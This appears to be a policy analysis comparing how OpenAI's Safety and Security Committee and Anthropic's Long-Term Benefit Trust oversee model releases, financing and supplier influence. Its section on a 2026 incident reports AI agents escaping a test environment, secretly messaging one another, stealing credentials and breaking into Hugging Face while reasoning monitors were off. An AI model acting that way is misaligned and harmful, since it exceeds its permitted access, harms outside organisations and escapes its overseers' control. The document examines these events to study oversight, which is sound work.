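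He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusals protect the government's work from his role at OpenAI, but he will still divide his time between the two.

### Directors with business ties to OpenAI

Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. The *OpenAI Report Card* uses court documents to describe a more direct conflict. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes. The *Report Card* also puts Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at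 more than $2 billion in total. Most of that is in Helion, an energy company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank can change its AI supplier, and its chief executive probably has little personal money at stake in OpenAI's next release. A director who owns part of a supplier gains more directly when OpenAI grows. D'Angelo's stake matters most for safety because he sits on the SSC. He could recuse himself from a vote on the Cerebras contract, but recusal is harder to apply to a model release, which may increase demand for chips even if the proposal doesn't mention Cerebras.

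In June 2026, OpenAI described every Foundation director except Altman as independent on its website, including Taylor and D'Angelo. Not For Private Gain believes most of the directors on both boards have ties to OpenAI's business that could affect their judgment. Both can be right, because OpenAI's count excludes only managers. The memorandum requires three committees of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of who sat on them, or even that they existed.

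### What the safety committee can see

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He receives the information that the Group's directors regularly get, and any other information they get on AI safety and security. Christiano also observes the Group's board, but the memorandum gives these rights only to the committee's chair, so Christiano's access appears to depend on OpenAI's continued agreement.

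Kolter's rights cover only what reaches the Group's board, so they do not help when staff misunderstand a warning or keep it to themselves. OpenAI had such warnings in 2026. That July, agents running on its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but had not understood why this mattered. In late June, the company's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

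It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier signs. If the Group's board was never told of them, Kolter could have attended every board meeting and read every board paper without learning of them. OpenAI later said the SSC would oversee its investigation.

The committee can also ask for more information than the company first provides. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had often requested information or further data before its final review of a model, and that these requests had delayed releases. This is good evidence that the committee examines what the company sends it. But to find a problem the company has missed, it would need people who can search the records and run tests.

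### Staff and services

The memorandum offers a way to get such people. Under a Support and Services Agreement, the Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. These can include access to research and models, and Group employees' time. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

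On paper, the Foundation could require a team of engineers to repeat a safety test. But its board would have to want this, and nine of the board's 11 members are also responsible for the Group's costs and launch dates. The borrowed engineers would be checking their own employer's work before going back to their usual jobs there. Staff who worked only for the committee could more easily give it bad news.

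Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement called for full-time staff and consulting experts, on the grounds that a few part-time directors could not effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programs and general operations but had no chief executive. In an August recruitment notice, it appealed to scientists, grantmakers and operators.

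Taylor's testimony in the Musk case suggests the same. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer was about research, and the Foundation does not need its own laboratory to oversee one. But "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description from the chair of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety. The Support and Services Agreement is not public, so the SSC may have help that outsiders cannot see. Christiano's appointment soon after the September report added expertise to the committee but did not give it staff.

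Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each, taught by the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training can help directors remember which role they are in when they vote, but it cannot make the two roles compatible. It is also strange for a company officer to teach the Foundation's directors the limits of their loyalty to the company.

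Anthropic's trustees have no overlapping directors to keep them informed. They advise the company's board and leadership, and may learn about its work that way. The directors they elect see the board's papers, but directors normally have to keep board business confidential, so it is unclear how much they can tell the trustees. Anthropic's earlier charter gave the Trust advance notice of major actions. Such notice is useful before a single large event, but it would not alert the trustees to a run of small safety failures like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

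### Annual reports on the mission

Public reports could let outsiders check some of this. Anthropic issued a Public Benefit Report in 2026 that closes with a commentary from the Trust. This format lets the mission body speak for itself regularly, although in a document the company publishes. The commentary will be most useful if the trustees are willing to record their disagreements in it.

OpenAI's reporting obligation is stricter than the one in Delaware's PBC law. Under the memorandum, the Group must, at least once a year, issue fully public reports that demonstrate progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found none in early September 2026, when the first was not yet due. None appeared to have been published by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but "at least annually" most naturally means within a year,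 so OpenAI appears to be late.

Before the deadline, Not For Private Gain had said the report should cover when the SSC had required safeguards or delayed a model, what OpenAI had told the committee about the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack, and how much money and staff the committee had. It also asked OpenAI to release the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's powers. The memorandum relies on that resolution but quotes only a few words of it. For now, the most detailed public account of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony, which he gave only because Musk had sued.

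## What investors, founders and business partners control

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the corporate board decides how to raise and spend money. Under Delaware's usual rules, a board sets budgets, borrows, and issues any shares the charter already authorizes. A merger, a sale of nearly all the assets, or an increase in the number of authorized shares also needs a stockholder vote. Both companies have added their own conditions.

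| Decision | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and borrowing | Board | Board |
| Issuing shares | Board, but the Foundation must approve most new shares that vote on directors | Board, up to the number the charter authorizes |
| Sale or merger | Board, with the Foundation's approval | Board, then a stockholder vote in which the founders' share carries 50.1% |

Anthropic's Trust has no vote on any of these matters, but it elects most of the board, which decides on them first. A sale of Anthropic would therefore need support from both the board and the founders.

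### OpenAI's owners and its single board

In October 2025, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI Group, employees and other investors held about 47%, and the Foundation held the remaining 26%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Before the restructuring, investors were entitled only to a share of the profits, capped at 100 times their original holding, and the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap. Now every holder's stake grows in proportion to the company's value. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which is also when AI would have changed the economy most. Transformer cites the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

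The California memorandum requires the Group's board to have an independent majority and three committees: audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. The Group's full board remains responsible for both money and safety, and its committees' decisions can affect safety even when they aren't about a model. For example, if the compensation committee ties bonuses to revenue, executives have a personal reason to oppose delays for safety.

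Having one board also weakens the clause that makes directors consider only the mission on safety issues. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. Approving a contract like that looks like a commercial decision, so directors may weigh profit. When they later decide whether to delay a model, they must set profit aside, but the company still has to pay for the computing. That gives them a strong reason to treat revenue as a means to the mission.

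Microsoft has no power to appoint OpenAI's directors. Its influence comes from its contracts, its stake and its importance as a supplier, which already mattered in the crisis of November 2023. Under the 2025 deal, it kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032 and will reportedly receive about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI.

### Anthropic's offering and its non-voting owners

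Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic, the public offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. The company received $91.6 billion, and the rest went to stockholders who sold some of their shares. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26.0 billion of Class N stock at the same price in a private sale.

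Anthropic's widely reported value of about $1.5 trillion includes shares it has not yet issued. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts about 13.2 billion shares outstanding before the underwriters' extra shares, worth $1.10 trillion at the offer price. Adding employee options, convertible notes and other promised stock brings the total to 18.1 billion shares and $1.51 trillion.

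Class A and Class N shares have the same economic rights, so each share would receive the same dividend or sale proceeds. Non-voting Class N stock generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party, according to Anthropic's prospectus. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, the funds could vote the shares.

After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, each more than the seven founders combined. If all Class N shares could vote, Amazon and Google would have about 28% of the ordinary votes. The founders' special share would normally outweigh them, but Class A holders decide the general board seats when the founders have no majority among themselves. In that situation, Amazon and Google could strongly influence who sits on the board that negotiates with them as suppliers. Google also competes with Anthropic through its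 Gemini models. Keeping both companies out of the vote avoids these conflicts of interest and probably makes their investments easier to defend to competition regulators.

Amazon's holding could grow considerably. It lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through notes that convert into 1.84 billion Class N shares, but its agreement caps its ownership at 12%. Cape Fear Advisors report that only about 293 million of those shares converted at the offering. The rest wait for room under the cap, without which Amazon would own 23.6%. (Amazon's 14.6% is already above 12%, so the cap evidently uses a different share count or leaves out some of Amazon's stock.)

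Google has a similar cap of 14.99%. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) says these caps offer Anthropic little protection, because each investor can waive its own. However, an investor that did so would get more non-voting stock and no board seat.

The founders have gained some votes from shares they do not own. Two charities gave Dario Amodei the right to vote their stock through irrevocable proxies filed with the prospectus, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. This adds to his influence if the founders disagree.

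### The investors' former veto

Before the offering, investors with voting preferred stock had more power on the board. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director those investors elected, according to loops. An unpublished agreement listed the decisions. Four votes on a full board of seven make 57%, so the Trust's four directors would have needed the investors' director or one of the Amodeis to approve anything on the list.

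By September 2026, the charter had reduced this right to a financial penalty. The board could issue authorized stock by a simple majority, but if the investors' director objected to certain stock issuances, such as those for a new employee option plan, anti-dilution terms applied. These typically compensate existing holders by letting their preferred stock convert into more ordinary shares. loops thought that a private investors' rights agreement probably gave the director other powers.

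The offering ended investors' right to elect a director. The Trust's directors have gained some freedom, because a simple majority can now decide financial questions that once needed a fifth vote or an investor's consent.

### Compute, staged funding and debt

Suppliers have other kinds of influence. Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power to train and sell its models, and the companies that provide it also finance Anthropic.

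| Partner | What Anthropic must pay | Financing still available after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion for computing | Up to $10 billion, which can depend on revenue targets |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion for computing | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion for computing | None disclosed |
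| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in equipment rent over five years | Up to $42 billion in notes, only to pay the rent |

Anthropic must make its minimum payments to the three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can end those agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to Zinner. Anthropic may also spend up to $120.5 billion under a contract with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of its rival SpaceX, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore cut costs during a pause, but it could also lose capacity if SpaceXAI decided to withdraw it from a competitor.

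Partners also help Anthropic reach customers. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy software through providers such as Amazon, supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Google's financing is tied most closely to Anthropic's sales. Anthropic can request the money until December 2030, but it must meet conditions in certain computing contracts and targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can defer the funding tied to any revenue target Anthropic misses. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the amount was originally $20 billion and that Google's $10 billion purchase at the offering halved it. Rijo gives $30 billion as the sum Google can tie to targets, perhaps because he includes $10 billion that Google had already paid.

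Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity, not revenue, so a delayed release need not affect it. But Amazon also has a right of set-off, which means that when its notes mature, it can recover what Anthropic owes by withholding payments it would otherwise make to Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

Under their financing agreement, Anthropic can issue notes to Broadcom in place of rent, but Broadcom never provides cash. Interest on the notes is added to the debt. Rijo reports an annual rate of 9% on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on those issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". With quarterly compounding, $10 billion of notes would grow in a year by about $930 million at the lower rate and nearly $1.4 billion at the higher one. Anthropic can therefore keep its equipment when cash is short, but it will owe more later.

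Outsiders can check only some of these terms. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the filings on 18 of Anthropic's relationships with suppliers, investors and data-center hosts, and found that both sides had named the relationship in only four cases.

### From a missed target to a safety decision

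Pressure to release a model would come through Anthropic's finances, since none of these contracts is known to let a supplier order a release. Suppose Anthropic's safety team wants to hold back a flagship model for three months. The revenue figures below are invented because the real targets are secret.

1. Anthropic expects $80 billion of revenue over 12 months, and Google's target is $78 billion. The delay costs $4 billion in sales, so revenue comes to $76 billion and the company misses the target.
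2. Google may now defer its remaining $10 billion. Because the target covers a full year, the lost sales stay in the calculation for 12 months, although later growth may make up for them.
3. Anthropic still has to pay for its computing. It had about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, according to Zinner. That averages $5.9 billion a month, or nearly $18 billion over the delay.
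4. The company can spend its savings, sell more shares or pay Broadcom in notes. If investors have reacted badly to the delay, new shares will bring in less money.
5. The finance chief can predict all of this before the board decides. The directors would therefore consider the cost of waiting alongside the test results, even if nobody at Google had ever mentioned the model.

At the end of 2026, this pressure would be weak. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds after fees. Together they would cover about three and a half years of commitments at the coming year's rate, even without any revenue, though the company has other costs. Losing Google's $10 billion would be an inconvenience. But commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure,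 and Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing. A pause could therefore be much harder to afford in 2029 than at the end of 2026.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that boards prepare for this by "funding the pause". Before approving a launch, directors would ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that continue, the promises to customers, and the effects on cash and executive pay. If the model shows a financial crisis, the company has formal authority to pause but cannot readily use it. The test is sensible, and Anthropic's large reserves suggest that the company would currently pass. Directors would need to repeat the test whenever they approved another large contract.

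### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Some of the warnings are about too little safety. The company says its models may develop faster than it can add adequate safeguards, which could "adversely affect our business". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

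Other passages warn investors that caution may cost the company money. Before each release, a team at Anthropic tests how the model could help cyberattackers. According to Sharma, the filing says that such assessments may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. This kind of disclosure makes it harder for a stockholder to claim later that the company hid the possibility, though it does not commit Anthropic to delay anything.

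Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how limiting the use of its models can hurt its business. The company refused a term that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns that, however the case ends, the company could suffer "significant reputational harm" and customers could delay purchases or demand extra protections.

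After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that the company would not slow frontier development on its own and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, which is evidence that it will give up some revenue on principle. This is weaker evidence about whether it would delay a flagship model, which could cost more and help competitors directly.

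### Protected founders and a dependent company

Anthropic presents the founders' voting power as a protection for its mission, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus. A Reuters story, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), describes the arrangement as insulating the company's leaders from market forces. This is partly right, because investors who dislike a costly delay can sell their shares or complain, but they cannot replace the Amodeis while most of the founders agree.

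However, the founders also own ordinary shares worth about $140 billion at the offer price. Their voting power protects them from other investors' wish for profit, but they still have their own reason to want it. Anthropic did not need that voting power to refuse the Pentagon, because it did so months before the founders received their special share.

The other view is that Anthropic's dependence on suppliers restores the market pressure. The founders can outvote Google at a stockholder meeting, but Anthropic still has to pay for computing, and they cannot make Google release money it has a right to defer. Weiss (2026), in a law-review article, lists informal control among the blind spots of start-up governance, and these contracts show how it could work at a very large company. The suppliers also want Anthropic to grow quickly, because they profit from selling it computing power and from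 the value of its shares.

They also have reasons not to push Anthropic too hard. Google's stake was worth about $147 billion at the offer price, and a financial crisis at Anthropic would threaten both that stake and a contract worth more than $100 billion. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

For now, the founders' protection is probably stronger than the suppliers' influence, because Anthropic has enough cash to withstand a missed target. That could reverse as more of its commitments fall due. The directors can limit this risk by insisting that new computing contracts let Anthropic postpone payments during a safety delay. Once a contract is signed, Anthropic can add that right only if the supplier agrees.

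## Who can halt the release of a model

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive ordinarily decides whether to release a model. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule that decision. Anthropic briefs its Trust on safety matters and informs it of decisions, but the trustees can refuse consent in only one situation.

### The release procedure at OpenAI

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and AI research. Stokel-Walker and Not For Private Gain describe the steps that lead to a release:

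1. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, judges which thresholds the model has crossed and whether its safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation.
2. Sam Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The SSC can require more safeguards or halt the release.

The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the SSC's powers in two paragraphs, which differ slightly. Paragraph 9 gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, and the Foundation and the Group were to write that right into a contract. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release.

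If the committee has not finished its review by launch day, the model must wait if the committee has a true approval right, but can go out if the committee only has a power to halt and does not use it. The contract should settle which power the committee has, but it is not public. OpenAI agreed to give the attorney general a copy and must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the contractual right was still in place.

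The power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because the thresholds can fall out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had not revised the Preparedness Framework for 17 months. The framework contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then designated its Astra model as critical for cyberattacks without having added them. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards. When the written rules don't cover a case, the decision depends on someone's judgment, and the SSC is the only body outside management with a known right to impose its own.

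### Whom the mission-only clause binds

The mission-only clause, in paragraph 8 of the memorandum, requires the Group's directors to ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on safety and security issues. It also applies to SSC members when they act for the committee.

The clause does not mention the chief executive or the Safety Advisory Group, who handle the first two steps of a release. Altman is also a director, so he must disregard profit when he votes on a safety issue, but the clause does not expressly apply when he approves a model as chief executive. Arguably, he acts under the board's authority, and directors who may consider only the mission cannot properly let him consider anything else. That reading is sensible, but it would constrain him in practice only if the directors asked for his reasons, and no published rule requires them to review each release.

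The phrase "safety and security" sets the limits of both the clause and the SSC's approval right. If an issue falls outside it, the directors may weigh profit and the committee loses its say. OpenAI has not published a definition, and several of its decisions could fall on either side:

- In February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. It was a sale, but it also determined how a military might use the models. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed it.
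- Astra reportedly uses a technique that makes the model smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. An engineer could call that an efficiency gain, while a safety reviewer would see the loss of a safeguard.
- OpenAI promised in a separate paragraph of the memorandum to keep reducing risks to teenagers. It is unclear whether the SSC must approve a product that might harm them.

The memorandum gives the Foundation's board the last word on disputes over staff and services, but it has no such rule for disputes over what counts as safety. If the SSC decides what counts, a loose definition could even help it, because the committee could claim authority over any decision that worried it. If management decides, the committee may never hear about the doubtful cases.

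### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Zico Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said that the committee's requests for information before its final review had caused delays, and that there were also "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

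This shows that the committee is more than a formality, since Kolter was under oath and releases were in fact delayed. His mention of a "final review" also suggests that the SSC normally examines a model before launch, which is closer to a right to approve releases than a power to object to them.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why, or whether OpenAI changed anything during the delays. His words could describe a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for a new safeguard. The dates are also unknown. The SSC existed before the October 2025 restructuring, so one or both requests may have come under the old structure, when investors had different rights and the company had no mission-only clause.

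The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Management may have accepted that the committee had the final say, or the requests may have caused too little disruption to be worth contesting. Because Kolter used the word "requested", it is unclear whether the SSC has ever had to order anything. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the committee has not yet had to hold back a flagship model against the chief executive's wishes.

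### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole credentials, copied private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the incident. Not For Private Gain's account, drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures, lets readers trace who noticed what.

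| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Isolated agents exchange messages | An OpenAI team, which did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity leads back to a cyber evaluation | OpenAI's responders, who advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | OpenAI staff, who repaired it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | Whoever approved the restart |
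| Between 7 and 16 July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI, which then realizes that its models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to stop before the attack. It was not running its automated monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Not For Private Gain concludes that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable, and the dates support that view. Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain traces those cases to a vendor's configuration errors and regards OpenAI's case as arguably the most serious.

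The most important decision for governance came on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its evaluations three days after the agents had crashed a server. On any ordinary reading, this was a safety and security decision about model development, which paragraph 9 covers. The SSC could have insisted on working monitors first, and the mission-only clause would have required directors to ignore the cost of a longer pause. But OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart. A manager or engineer probably approved it as a routine repair, and neither the committee's powers nor the clause affects a decision made entirely within the engineering department.

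It is still unknown whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier signs. The committee either failed to act on a series of warnings or could not use its authority because it did not know there was anything to stop. The second explanation seems more likely, since the staff closest to the problem did not recognize its importance and so had little reason to report it. That problem is also easier to fix, because OpenAI could require staff to tell the committee within a day or two whenever a model gets out of its test environment, even if the escape looks harmless.

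After the incident, management showed that it could stop work by itself. On 18 August it announced that many Astra training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing a technical report on the break-in. Not For Private Gain's account of these weeks mentions no SSC decision on the pause or the restart. The committee may well have approved both, though OpenAI would then have good reason to publicize it.

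### The release procedure at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect in July and was still current in early December. It centers on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development and release plans that depend on it. They must send the report and their decisions to the board and the Trust, but only afterward.

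The board does not normally vote on a release. Kevin Frazier, a Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such decisions. A three-to-three split among Anthropic's directors would therefore let a release go ahead, although a majority could order management to wait.

The exception applies when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, so a tied board vote or a refusal by the trustees would block the plan. This is the closest that Anthropic's Trust comes to having a veto like the SSC's.

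For example, Anthropic might have a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, while a rival already sells one that is almost as useful to them. Anthropic would need the trustees' approval if it argued that holding its model back would protect hardly anyone, but not if it argued that its own safeguards make an attack unlikely. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so management would presumably judge which argument the release depends on. The veto also applies to the periodic report, not to each model. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require the Trust to approve it.

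Anthropic's policy has no general procedure for granting exceptions. The company can depart from the safeguards it has described as long as it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, usually in the next Risk Report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but the policy does not entitle the Trust to the same notice.

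The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The trustees' veto comes from this policy, which the board could rewrite over their objections, although they elect most of the board. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. One of them strengthened the Trust, and since April the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic also needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

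The February version made a larger change in the other direction by narrowing Anthropic's commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company committed in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It now promises to delay only in limited circumstances, including when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or when all competitors with similar models have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

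Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The argument is serious, but it makes Anthropic's standards depend on its rivals' behavior. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asked in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News whether growing competition would lead AI companies to rethink their guardrails, a question Anthropic had already partly answered.

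### The research threshold of November 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two.

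In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

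Anthropic made the declaration in its prospectus, a document for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

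Under the policy, management decided whether Anthropic had met the threshold. The Trust has no vote on such decisions. METR could examine the evidence and publish its disagreement, but not overrule the company. Management also proposes changes to the definition it applies. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. The company argued that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which is reasonable. But when the same people revise a test and decide whether they have met it, someone else needs to check their work. Here, the board and the Trust had a role in the revision, and METR had a role in checking the result.

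Meeting the threshold triggered plans that include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, and closer study of how Anthropic's models behave, but it did not oblige the company to pause. At this level, Anthropic also recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even a malicious employee with full access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow this standard alone.

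A difference in wording could postpone some of the other duties. Outside review becomes mandatory for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold, but Anthropic's declaration was about models it expects to build. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic could therefore argue that no current model is highly capable. The trustees can avoid this dispute by using their own power to request a review.

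The trustees' first real opportunity to intervene will be the next Risk Report, due by the end of February 2027. Anthropic will need their consent if it judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies continuing mainly by what its rivals are doing.

### A veto compared with appointments

The two companies' procedures are alike until the mission body becomes involved.

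| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risks | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Mission body's direct power | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | The Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk |
| Mission body's power over the board | The Foundation appoints every director | The Trust elects four of seven |
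| Regular public evidence | No reports on the SSC's decisions | Redacted Risk Reports |

A direct veto is much faster. If testers find a serious flaw on Tuesday in a model due out on Thursday, the SSC can meet on Wednesday and stop it. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their four directors to call a board meeting and overrule the chief executive. If one director refused, the trustees could try to replace that person, but the model would probably be out before they had finished. They could still press Anthropic to withdraw it, which is possible because customers use its flagship models through the company or its cloud partners. Withdrawal would not undo any harm the model had already done, and it would anger customers who relied on it.

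Anthropic has done more to supply information. Its trustees receive regular briefings, the Risk Reports, and staff criticisms of those reports. An outside reviewer normally gets an unredacted report. METR's work shows how much such a reviewer can learn. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks analyzing internal data and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

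The trustees may be less able than the SSC to use the information they receive. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports this view. The SSC has two specialists, Kolter and Paul Christiano, who can probably tell a weak safety test from a strong one, but it has little visible staff to look for problems that the company has missed.

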